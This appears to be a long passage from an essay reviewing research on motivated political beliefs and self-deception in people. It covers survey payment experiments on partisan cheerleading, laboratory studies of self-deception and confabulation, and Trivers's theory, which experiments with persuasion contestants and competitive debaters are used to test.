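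The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Suppose the tariffs would cost each of 300 million people $1,000. The expected harm from her vote is $300 billion divided by 60 million, or $5,000. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only a tenth of a cent, this harm matters as much to her as the $5. Caplan himself thinks that people mostly vote for what they take to be the common good, so selfishness can't fully explain their carelessness. More likely, few voters ever make this calculation, and they don't learn its result from anything that happens to them afterwards.

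Caplan explains why false political beliefs do little harm to the person who holds them, and signalling theories add a reason to want them. Many researchers accept some combination of the two. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Williams (2023) notes that many who think party loyalty biases belief also regard the bias as practically rational. Being well informed about politics gives a person little advantage, while bias can bring emotional, social and even material benefits.

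### Why not just say it?

Dana's friends can only infer her beliefs from what she says. If they reward her for saying that tariffs work, she could get the full reward while privately doubting it, and the signaling theory would explain her remarks without explaining any belief.

Simler answers this objection in an appendix to his Melting Asphalt essay, *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*. Like von Hippel and Trivers, he argues that believing a falsehood takes less effort than lying and is harder to detect, especially when a pretence would have to last for years in front of several audiences. He adds that lying is still better when acting on the false belief would be dangerous. For example, it is safer to smile at a treacherous colleague without coming to believe that he is nice.

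The laboratory studies in which people spotted lies only slightly more often than chance count against part of this reply. Dana's friends probably can't read insincerity in her face, but they may well notice if she defends tariffs on Friday and complains about them on Sunday. Caplan's argument helps here, because sincerity about tariffs costs Dana only a twentieth of a cent, so it is worth it if it saves her even a little effort. Together, the theories predict that people will be sincerely wrong about distant matters such as tariffs and will quietly pretend about matters that affect their own plans.

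But Dana may have options besides believing and lying, such as the indifference to truth that Dunning described. *Showing our seams*, a reply to Funkhouser, argues that he leaves out signals that are less than full beliefs, and that these may form a more natural category than the beliefs he describes. Westra argues in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* that observers use two concepts of belief, one to predict what a person will do and another to learn about her social identity. If Dana's friends are using the second, they may not care whether she would bet money on tariffs.

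The argument about absurdity has the same weakness. Outsiders will mock Dana for saying that a leader has never made a mistake, whether or not she believes it, so saying it can be a credible signal on its own. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy makes the related argument that some people who say they believe that the Earth is flat, or that senior Democrats abuse kidnapped children, are insincere.

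### Paying for honest answers

Political scientists have tested whether survey answers are sincere by paying respondents for correct ones. American surveys had long found that supporters of the president's party describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do. Unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, for example, but in 1988 only about 30% of strong Democrats said that it had improved, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. Many of the other strong Democrats may have been sincerely mistaken, but some may have answered as they did to avoid praising Reagan, which is called expressive responding.

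For *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran two experiments, one in a 2008 national survey and the other with online workers in 2012. They asked factual questions with partisan implications and rewarded some participants for correct answers, which cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. In the second experiment, they also paid some participants a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and only about a fifth of the gap remained.

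Paying for "don't know" matters because a reward for correct answers alone gives people who don't know the answer no reason to say so. If a question has four possible answers and a correct one pays $1, someone with no idea can expect 25 cents whichever she picks, so she may as well pick the one that flatters her party. If "don't know" pays 30 cents, she can expect to earn more by admitting she doesn't know. The large effect of this payment suggests that many partisans had no firm belief, but it doesn't show that the two parties secretly agreed on the facts.

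Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed nationally representative samples of 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage looking up the answers. In the first survey, some people could earn $1 for each correct answer. In the second, a third of the people could earn $2, and another third saw only a message asking them to be as accurate as possible. Both the money and the message significantly reduced the partisan gap in answers, and the money reduced it no more than the message did.

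A polite request alone seems unlikely to stop people from lying for their party. Prior and colleagues offer another explanation. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. If she has a reason to be careful, she may notice that this is a poor way to guess. Her original answer was biased but sincere. Payments can therefore shrink the gap either by discouraging insincere answers or by making people think harder, and we can't tell which from the size of the effect.

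To rule out careless guessing, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks asked a question that required no prior knowledge. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, they showed some of their 1,388 respondents two photographs, one of Trump's crowd and one of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the photograph with the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. At least some of these Republicans were almost certainly saying something they could see was false. Because the honest answer was obvious to everyone, the study can't show how much of a partisan gap would remain if people answered honestly. But most Republicans, about 85%, were unwilling to give an answer they could see was false.

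Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked about more heated controversies, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Their 2,700 participants each chose one of five news articles to read before rating a claim as true or false, and some could earn money for correct ratings. Dolan (2020) reports in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that the payments reduced the partisan gap in ratings only slightly. They also had no effect on which articles people chose, although someone who secretly distrusted her party's favourite news sources should have avoided them when money was at stake.

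### The newest studies

Since then, evidence for sincerity has grown. Graham and Yair (2023) studied the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election. They tried five ways of getting people to drop an insincere answer and found no expressive responding with any of them. One was a list experiment, in which some people saw a list of statements and others saw the same list plus the election claim. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, for instance, about 30% of people must have agreed with the added claim, but nobody could tell which people. This anonymity removes the pressure to please an audience, but people can still get private satisfaction from supporting their side.

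In 2026 Matthew Graham published a re-analysis of 44 American studies covering 242 questions. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the title of a short summary, states the main result. On average, Democrats and Republicans differed by 19% of the response scale under ordinary conditions and by 14%, about three quarters as much, when researchers took steps to discourage expressive responding. Paying for correct answers removed about a third of the gap, somewhat more than average, which makes the effects that Bullock and colleagues found look unusually large. List experiments had never found expressive responding, so the null result from the one about the 2020 election is weaker evidence than it seems.

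Graham also found little evidence that strong partisans were more prone to expressive responding than people who only leaned towards a party. This is some evidence against the idea that survey answers are displays of loyalty, since strong partisans should enjoy the display most. But strong partisans may also believe more of what they say, which would leave them less room to give answers they don't believe.

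Graham's own experiment ran in April and May 2025, after Trump's return to office had reversed the parties' opinions of the economy. More than 2,800 American adults predicted official economic figures that hadn't been released, so they couldn't look up the answers. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reported that among people who weren't offered money, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. Among those who could earn $2 for a correct prediction, the gap was 0.38, about 86% as large, and the small reduction could easily have been chance. The people who could earn money took longer and looked up more information, so they were trying, but they wrote down much the same reasons as everyone else.

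A 2026 Bank of Canada working paper, *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, finds that partisanship affects what people expect for the economy but not what they expect for themselves. Household spending also changes little after large swings in partisan optimism. Caplan would predict this pattern, because a household that misjudges its own income bears the consequences. But people also know far more about their own jobs than about the national economy, and that alone would make them rely less on their party when predicting their own finances.

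Paying people for correct answers can show whether they believe what they say, but not why they believe it. Suppose that Dana came to believe in tariffs years ago because her friends approved. If a researcher offers her $2 for the right answer to a question about tariffs, she will give the wrong one in good faith and miss out on the money. Someone who has no such friends but read a bad article will do the same.

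## Do people mislead themselves in experiments?

Surveys can show that people sincerely hold a false belief, but they rarely show what evidence those people have against it. In a laboratory, researchers can supply the evidence, give some people a motive to ignore it, and then ask everyone what they believe. Measuring beliefs this way is difficult because someone who has deceived herself will give a sincere but misleading answer.

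### Looking for two beliefs at once

In *Self-deception*, the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim (1979) counted people as self-deceived only if they held two contradictory beliefs at the same time, were unaware of one of them, and had a motive for being unaware of it. Gur and Sackeim tested for this with recorded voices, because people tend to dislike the sound of their own. Sixty students listened to clips and said whose voice they heard, while the researchers measured how well their skin conducted electricity, which rises when people sweat. Students who failed to recognise their own voice often had the physical reaction that goes with recognising it. The researchers treated the spoken answer as one belief and the skin's reaction as the other.

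In a second experiment, another 60 students were first made to either succeed or fail at a task. Those who had failed then made more mistakes identifying their own voices, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes identifying other people's. This fits the idea that people who have just failed would rather not be reminded of themselves.

But sweating doesn't show that listeners believed the voice was theirs, because the body may react to a familiar sound before the person has formed any opinion about it. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, reported almost the same results with someone else's voice, which listeners had no obvious motive to disown. The second experiment is better evidence of a motive, but not of two beliefs, since both results would follow if failure made people slower to claim a voice as theirs and success made them quicker.

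Newer work with the same measure has the same weakness. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes an experiment in which people sweated most when lying, least when telling the truth, and an intermediate amount when unsure how well they had performed. The researchers interpreted the intermediate sweating as a trace of unconscious deception, but being unsure can also make people sweat.

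In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 students to hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear. The students then heard that people have one of two types of heart, and that people with one type live longer. Some heard that people with the healthier type tolerate cold better after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it less well. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water. Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was linked to a longer life, although keeping an arm in cold water does nothing for the heart.

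Most of the students also denied having tried to change how long they held on. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of them believed they had not tried while unconsciously believing that they had. Mele disagreed, arguing that wanting a healthy heart, and knowing what would be a sign of one, could make a student hold on longer without her believing at any level that she was doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, replied that something in her must then register both her natural limit and the faked one. That is not obvious, since a student who hopes to last longer may pay less attention to the pain. This would make the water bearable for longer, and nothing in her would have to keep track of how long she would otherwise have managed.

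The minority who admitted trying were pessimistic about their hearts, so self-deception apparently failed in people who noticed it. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra describe further evidence of such denial from a 2014 experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, in which people played down their effort on a task when the result was good news about, for example, their skin.

The best candidates for holding two contradictory beliefs at once are people with brain damage. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a man who seemed unaware of anything on his left after a stroke. Researchers asked him whether a target was present on a screen. When there was none, he searched for a while before answering. When there was one on his left, he said "no" almost at once, as if he had seen it and knew there was no point in looking elsewhere. Neil Levy has argued that some patients who deny being ill or paralysed also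 hold two contradictory beliefs, though *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* challenges his reading of the evidence. Even if Levy is right, it would be risky to generalise from these patients to people like Dana, whose brains are intact.

Nobody has convincingly shown that healthy people hold two contradictory beliefs in the way Gur and Sackeim required. This is a serious problem for their definition, but not for Mele's, which needs only a motive that biases how a person treats evidence.

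### Taking credit for the answer key

In 2011 Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely published an experiment designed not to rely on unconscious beliefs. National Geographic's *People don't know when they're lying to themselves* describes how the researchers gave 76 students a maths test, with an answer key at the bottom of the page for half of them. All the students then predicted their scores on a second, longer test that they knew would have no key. Those who had seen the answers predicted 81% on average, and the others predicted 72%. The two groups did equally well on the second test.

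In another version, students could earn up to $20 depending on their second score and how accurately they had predicted it. Those who had seen the answers still overestimated their second score and earned less as a result, so they were probably not just boasting to the researchers. People also don't seem to anticipate this effect. When 36 others imagined taking the first test with an answer key, they expected the key to raise their score on that test but not their prediction for the next one.

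In 2021 the journal PNAS retracted a 2012 paper on honesty that Gino and Ariely had co-authored, after other researchers found evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct. Gino denies this, and Ariely denies fabricating data. None of this concerned the 2011 paper, but its finding is more reliable if other researchers' work supports it.

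Several other groups have tried the design. In *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, for example, 47 people estimated numbers of dots, and some of these people had the answers on the screen. According to Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, people who have had the answers typically predict higher scores in such studies. *(Motivated) False Beliefs* (Moldoveanu, 2025) describes an online version with 20 general-knowledge questions. The 62 people who had the answers predicted an average of 13.2 on a future test, while the 66 people without the answers predicted 11.3. A week later, the first group also remembered having done better on the original test.

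In this replication, however, the people with the answers had not scored significantly higher on the first test, so they can't have been taking credit for a score that the answers had raised. A more likely explanation is that questions look easier once you have seen the answers. This effect, called hindsight bias, doesn't require any motive.

The evidence about motive is mixed. Chance and colleagues found the largest overestimates among students who scored high on a questionnaire about flattering self-descriptions. Moldoveanu found a link between predictions and scores on a similar questionnaire only among people who had not seen the answers, and found no link between predictions and how moral people thought they were. However, when Chance and colleagues gave some students a certificate for their good first score, it raised the predictions only of those who had used the answer key. Hindsight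 alone wouldn't explain that, but the result comes from the original team. It seems clear that people overestimate themselves after seeing the answers, but the evidence that they do so because they want to is much weaker.

The original team's follow-up, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015), found that the inflated predictions fell as people got feedback on their real ability. On the website Many Co-Authors, Chance, Norton and Ariely state that Gino was not involved in collecting the study's data. If the finding is right, this kind of error can't last long where people regularly see their true scores.

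### When the self is the audience

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec begin their paper by describing a gathering of doctoral students. One of them, who had nothing to show for about six years of work, announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish it, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. Her anger is hard to explain if she was convinced of what she had said.

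They explain such cases by distinguishing three levels of belief. A deep belief drives what a person does and says, but she can't inspect it directly. A stated belief is what she says she believes. An experienced belief is what feels true to her after she hears her own statement. She attempts self-deception when she states something other than her deep belief, and succeeds if her experienced belief then matches the statement.

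Her words and actions are therefore signals to herself, and she may choose them partly for the good news they bring. In the model, she picks whatever has the highest total value:

Total value = ordinary value + λ × value of the news about herself

Here λ is the weight she puts on such news. If she doesn't realise that this motive affects her, she takes her own words at face value and feels reassured. If she does realise it, she discounts them but may still feel compelled to say them. Saying "I will finish on time" gives her little comfort because she always says it, but she would fully believe herself if she said "I won't finish". So she keeps saying she will finish to avoid admitting she won't, and gets angry at a friend who tells her she won't.

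To test the model, they had 85 Princeton students who knew no Korean sort 100 Korean characters into "male-like" and "female-like". The students earned two cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then sorted the same characters in a new order, but before seeing each one, they guessed whether it would be male-like or female-like. They earned two cents for each correct guess and two more for each correct classification, and didn't learn their scores until the end.

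Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she earlier called female. She can admit that her guess was wrong or decide that the character looks male after all. The only benefit of changing her mind is that she can go on thinking she guessed well. It can't make the guess correct, because the earlier group has already settled the answer, and she may lose the two cents for classifying. To vary the temptation, the researchers offered some students a $40 bonus for being among the three best guessers, and others the same bonus for being among the three best classifiers.

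Say that a correct guess is worth a to her, a correct classification is worth c, and she is sure deep down that the character is female. Calling it male loses her c. Calling it female destroys any hope that her guess was right. If she knows that she always confirms her guesses, calling it male leaves that hope at 50%. She will therefore call it male if

λ × a/2 > c

If a is 10 and c is 2, she does so whenever λ is above 0.4. If a is 2 and c is 10, she does so only when λ is above 10. A bonus for guessing should therefore produce more self-deception than a bonus for classifying.

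Students with the guessing bonus abandoned their original classification to agree with their guess in 23.4% of all trials. People sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so the researchers compared this with trials in which a student's guess matched her original classification and she abandoned both, which made up 8.6%. With the classifying bonus, the figures were 18.3% and 11.7%. The students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate classifiers at first, but lost their lead in the second round.

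Moderately biased students became more confident after confirming a guess. The most biased students did not, perhaps because they "confirmed" about three-quarters of guesses they knew were random, a success rate that even they would find hard to believe. They also answered unusually fast when confirming, so they don't seem to have been searching the character for masculine features.

This is good evidence that a motive can bias judgement even when the bias loses money and there is nobody to impress. It is weaker evidence for the three levels, because the researchers inferred awareness from how often students confirmed their guesses, and a first impression of a meaningless shape is hardly a deep belief. The guessing bonus may also have made students think harder about their guesses, so that having "male" in mind affected how the next character looked.

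### Making up reasons

People often can't say why they did something, even when they have no reason to hide it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% chose the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

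The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have been partly right. If the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer whichever pair they had looked at last, position affected their choice by changing how good each pair seemed. "It was the best quality" would then accurately describe what they were thinking, though they didn't know what had caused the thought.

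The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had never made. In an experiment they published with colleagues in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at most about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they usually gave reasons, an effect known as choice blindness. They sometimes mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they made the original choice. A few may have noticed the swap and been too polite to object, but politeness doesn't explain why they would mention those features. The explanations people give for choices they really made may be more accurate.

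The most famous made-up reason comes from a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. When they asked him to pick related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that explains behaviour without access to its causes.

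Part of the background to this story is now disputed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could indicate whether an object had appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where, using speech or either hand. This challenged the idea that the surgery creates two separate minds. But the patients still couldn't compare objects on opposite sides, so some information was not getting across, which is all the interpreter account requires. The more important limit is that P.S. had no motive for his mistake. Like Kurzban's press secretary, he was sincerely wrong, because his left hemisphere lacked the facts.

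In other experiments, people also had a motive to mislead themselves. National Geographic describes one in which 23 men chose between two sports magazines, one with broader coverage and the other with more features. They preferred whichever had a swimsuit cover, then said they had chosen it for the coverage or the features. In another, men chose a manager for a construction company. Sometimes the male candidate had more experience and the female candidate more education, and sometimes the reverse. The men usually preferred the male candidate and cited whichever qualification he had more of. They can't have been applying a fixed standard, but they may have known this and given those reasons to avoid embarrassment in front of the researchers.

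Together these experiments provide strong evidence that people misreport their reasons, often sincerely. They support one part of Simler and Hanson's thesis, that people are poor at identifying their own motives. But the stocking and swapped-photograph experiments don't test whether people are ignorant of their motives because that ignorance is useful.

### Arranging not to know

People can also avoid an unwelcome belief by avoiding the evidence. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in 2007. In their basic game, one person chose either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Only 26% took the $6. In another version, the chooser still saw which option paid her $6 and which paid her $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was best for both. She could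 find out for free by clicking a button.

About 44% of people didn't click to see the consequences of their choice. When the payments were in fact the same as in the basic game, 63% took the $6. Many people who act generously when they know the consequences seem content not to know them. Not knowing gives them what Dana and colleagues called "moral wiggle room".

This result has held up well. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. The chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. Why people avoid it is less certain. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance than when they only had to leave a button unpressed, so some of those who didn't press it may have been lazy or inattentive. Christine Exley and Judd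 Kessler studied over 4,600 people and concluded that concern for one's image plays a part, but a substantially smaller one than earlier researchers had supposed.

Avoiding information doesn't have to involve a false belief either. Someone who doesn't click can correctly think there is a 50% chance of hurting the stranger. She deceives herself only if she goes on to believe that the stranger is probably fine, or that she would have been generous if she had known.

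People who see bad news can still forget it. In a 2020 paper, the economist Florian Zimmermann gave people an intelligence test in groups of ten and told each of them whether they had done better or worse than three randomly chosen members of their group. At first, both good and bad news changed people's estimates of their rank. A month later, the good news still affected their estimates, but the bad news had lost most of its effect, and people who had received bad news were worse at recalling what they had been told. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced the bias, which suggests that some of them still remembered the bad news but hadn't made the effort to recall it. Defenders of Trivers who think the mind keeps an accurate record would expect this.

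Matthew Stanley and colleagues failed in 2018 to replicate one finding on motivated forgetting, that people remember imagined unethical acts less clearly than other imagined acts. But in a 2022 paper, David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets found something like Zimmermann's result outside the laboratory. They studied store managers whose employer repeatedly ranked them against each other and paid them accordingly. The managers remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those with the most flattering memories also tended to be the most overconfident about the next round. Many were wrong about how good they were, despite plenty of feedback and the effect on their pay.

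## Does having someone to persuade change what people privately believe?

The store managers who remembered their results too favorably may have wanted to feel better, stay motivated or impress their employer. The last motive is Trivers's explanation. To isolate it, researchers have given some people but not others an audience to persuade, then compared the two groups' private beliefs.

### Contestants and employers

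The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran the most direct test, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). In a laboratory in Munich, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group.

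To give each person a financial reason to answer honestly, the researchers offered a €3 prize that she could win either by being in the top two or through a lottery. She stated the lottery's chance of winning at which she would be equally happy with either option. A computer then drew a chance at random. If it was higher than her number, she got a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, she won the prize if she was in the top two.

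Suppose Dana thinks she has a 60% chance of being in the top two but says 75%. If the computer draws 70%, she gets a bet she expects to win 60% of the time instead of a lottery that pays 70% of the time. If she says 45%, she may get a lottery that is worse than the bet. So she does best by saying what she believes.

On average, the contestants gave themselves a 62.0% chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and the people without an audience gave themselves 57.8%. Both averages should have been 50%, since only half of each group can be in the top two. The contestants were overconfident by about 12 percentage points, and the others by about 8.

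This first result is fragile. If the audience made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One person in the group without an audience put their chance of being in the top two at only 5%, and the result is no longer significant without that person. The researchers reply that this person was not in the top two, and that Trivers would expect such realism to be rarer among people with an audience. That is a fair reason to keep the data point, but a result that depends on one person out of 288 needs to be replicated.

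Schwardmann and van der Weele ran a second experiment with 400 new people. The contestants' private confidence averaged 60.8%, compared with 54.4% for the others, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Across both experiments, the prospect of persuading someone raised private confidence by about 6 percentage points. The researchers found suggestive evidence that people wanted to be more persuasive, but no evidence for the other motives they tested, such as avoiding guilt about lying, enjoying the thought of success, or wanting to seem consistent to the experimenter.

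Self-deception cost the contestants almost nothing. Suppose Dana overstates her chance by 6 points, and the computer is equally likely to draw any number. There is a 6% chance that the draw falls where her mistake matters, and if it does, she loses 3 points of winning chance on average:

0.06 × 0.03 × €3 ≈ €0.005

That is half a cent, compared with the €15 she could earn as a contestant, so she loses almost as little by being wrong as Caplan's voters do.

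### Does confidence persuade?

Trivers's theory also requires that the extra confidence make people more persuasive. Confident people might be persuasive for other reasons, such as charm, so Schwardmann and van der Weele randomly varied people's confidence. Before the meetings, a computer showed each contestant a ball from one of two imaginary urns. The urn for people in the top two held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and the urn for everyone else held 5 black and 15 red.

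A black ball was therefore good news, but not conclusive. A contestant who had given herself a 62% chance should have raised that to 83% after a black ball and lowered it to 35% after a red one. So two people who had done equally well could enter the meetings with very different confidence, purely by luck.

The people who had no audience in the first stage now acted as the employers. Each met four contestants, who each stated in one sentence their chance of being in the top two. The employers then had a few seconds to study each contestant's face and body language. Employers earned money for judging accurately who had done well, and contestants earned their €15 if a randomly chosen employer rated them in the top two.

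Among equally good contestants, those who had seen a black ball received ratings about 5.7 points higher out of 100. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised a contestant's rating by 0.32 points, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.07 and 0.57. Controlling for the number that contestants said aloud lowered the estimate only to 0.29, so employers seem to have responded to the contestants' manner as well as their words.

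This is good evidence that sincere confidence persuades people, but the benefit of self-deception in this experiment was small. If an audience raises Dana's confidence by 6 points, and each point adds 0.32 to her rating, her rating rises by about 2 points out of 100. That gain may be worthwhile when the mistake costs half a cent, but it would not justify a serious error about her own abilities.

In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting liars, where they were told to look for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that didn't match the person's words. Confidence had no clear effect on these employers, who seemed able to tell which contestants had really done well. The researchers had expected sincere confidence to help contestants more against trained employers, because a bluff would be easier to detect.

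This part of the experiment is weak evidence for or against Trivers's theory. At face value, the result would count against it, since even a little training would stop self-deception from working. But by chance, very few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the wrong colour, so the researchers could hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. It is also unclear why a lesson about lying would help anyone recognise intelligence.

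### Looking for convenient evidence

Von Hippel and Trivers think that people often deceive themselves by choosing what to look at. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, tested this with a quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. After the quiz, half the participants wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their own scores. The other half made their estimates first, without knowing that they would have to write an essay. Participants in both groups could earn up to $2 for an accurate estimate.

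Some participants could also check their answers to ten questions. When they chose the questions themselves, those who had to be persuasive tended to pick ones they had got right. They also ended up estimating their scores higher, and more confident participants wrote more convincing essays. But the effect on confidence was small. Among 600 online workers, those who had written the essay first thought they had got about 0.65 more questions right.

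Participants in this experiment argued their case before the researchers asked what they believed. Someone who has just written about how well she did may remember her good answers more easily than her bad ones. This is less of a problem for Schwardmann and van der Weele, whose contestants stated their beliefs before saying anything to an employer, though they could have started rehearsing in their heads.

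In 2017 Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel found a similar bias when people judged someone else. They paid some participants to argue in writing that a man called Mark was likeable, and others to argue that he was unlikeable. Participants could first watch as many short videos of him as they wanted. They tended to stop sooner when the early videos supported their case, and their own opinions of Mark shifted towards what they had to argue. Nobody in the study had any reason to feel good about Mark, so comfort is unlikely to explain the bias.

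### Picking a side in a lawsuit

Economists had noticed this kind of bias much earlier, while trying to explain why people go to court when both sides would save money by settling. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same evidence from a real lawsuit over a road accident. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, they privately guessed how much a judge would award. Plaintiffs guessed $14,527 more than defendants on average, and the gap between their opinions of a fair settlement was even larger, at $17,710.

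In a second experiment, some pairs of students learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. About 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who had known from the start. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people take in the evidence. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated this experiment in 2019, the effect on the students' judgements was about half as large as in the original, but still substantial.

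Babcock and Loewenstein also tested ways to reduce the bias. Telling students about it didn't help, because they assumed it affected the other side. But when students also had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between the two sides' guesses shrank from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. These students had little trouble finding the weaknesses once they had to look, which suggests they had neglected unwelcome evidence rather than carefully hidden it from themselves.

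These experiments test Trivers's theory less directly than they first appear to, because a plaintiff earns more if she gets a bigger settlement. She may believe the award will be high because she wants it to be, whether or not she has anyone to persuade.

The same is true of commissions. For "Bribing the self" (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues had 900 online workers advise a client about two investments, one of which paid the adviser a commission. Some learned about the commission before studying the investments and others afterwards. The timing made a difference of about 34 percentage points to the share who said the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission. But the researchers didn't pay for accurate answers to this question, so some advisers may just have been defending their recommendation.

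A smaller experiment by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche avoids that problem. Ninety-nine people chose an investment for themselves, and those who had earlier been offered a commission for recommending a particular one were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it. Dana's situation is similar, because she knew how much commission paid her long before she read the reviews, and she might well invest her own savings in a firm that used commission.

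### Debaters

Competitive debating comes closer to a natural experiment. Tournaments randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, so debaters can't infer anything about the motion's merits from the side they get. They then have 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments for *Self-Persuasion*, which the American Economic Review published the following year. Just before each debate, they asked the debaters about facts that would help one side. For example, if the motion was that the European Union should not have introduced freedom of movement, they asked whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. Debaters could win up to €50 for accurate answers.

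After only 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to argue for a motion thought factual claims that favoured it were more likely to be true than debaters assigned to argue against it did, by about 7.2 percentage points. They also gave the proposing side a better chance of winning the same debate in other rooms than their opponents did, by about 5.9 points. Confidence in their own speaking skill can't explain this second difference, because the question excluded their own debate. When debaters divided money between charities before the debate, their assigned side made no clear difference to how they divided it.

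Hearing the other side did little to correct the bias. After an hour of debate, the gap in beliefs about facts was 5.1 points and the gap in expected wins was 7.9, and neither had changed by a statistically significant amount. The debaters could name more arguments for the other side than before, so they had been listening. Differences between left-wing and right-wing debaters did narrow during the debate. Exchanging arguments can therefore bring people's views closer together, but seems to do so less when they are committed to winning.

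Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as less experienced ones, but just as much bias about which side would win. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on either bias. Adjudicators, most of whom had also debated, predicted the bias quite accurately, so the debaters were making a mistake that people in their own community know about.

In *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the same data to check the results. After they adjusted for debaters' beliefs at the start of the tournament, the effect on factual beliefs fell from 7.2 to 6.2 points, and it held up in all their other checks. But they found a shift only among debaters arguing for the motion, whose beliefs moved about 9.3 points in its favour, while the beliefs of those arguing against it hardly changed.

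Trivers's theory doesn't explain this difference. The difference may have arisen because the debaters answered different questions at the start of the tournament than before each debate. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, for their own beliefs. The adjudicators' average was 54.6%, compared with 60.5% for debaters proposing the motion and 51.5% for those opposing it. This suggests that both sides' beliefs had shifted, but the proposers' had shifted further.

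Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to suit the side they were later assigned scored slightly higher, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. This is only a hint that believing one's own case helps, and it comes from a setting where the judges are experts and everyone knows that the speakers did not choose their sides.

### Can people persuade themselves by accident?

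A debater who spends 15 minutes thinking of arguments for one side will have more arguments for that side in mind. If she forgets to allow for this, she will overrate her side even if she has no wish to deceive herself. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that these one-sided lists of arguments explained 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on expected wins.

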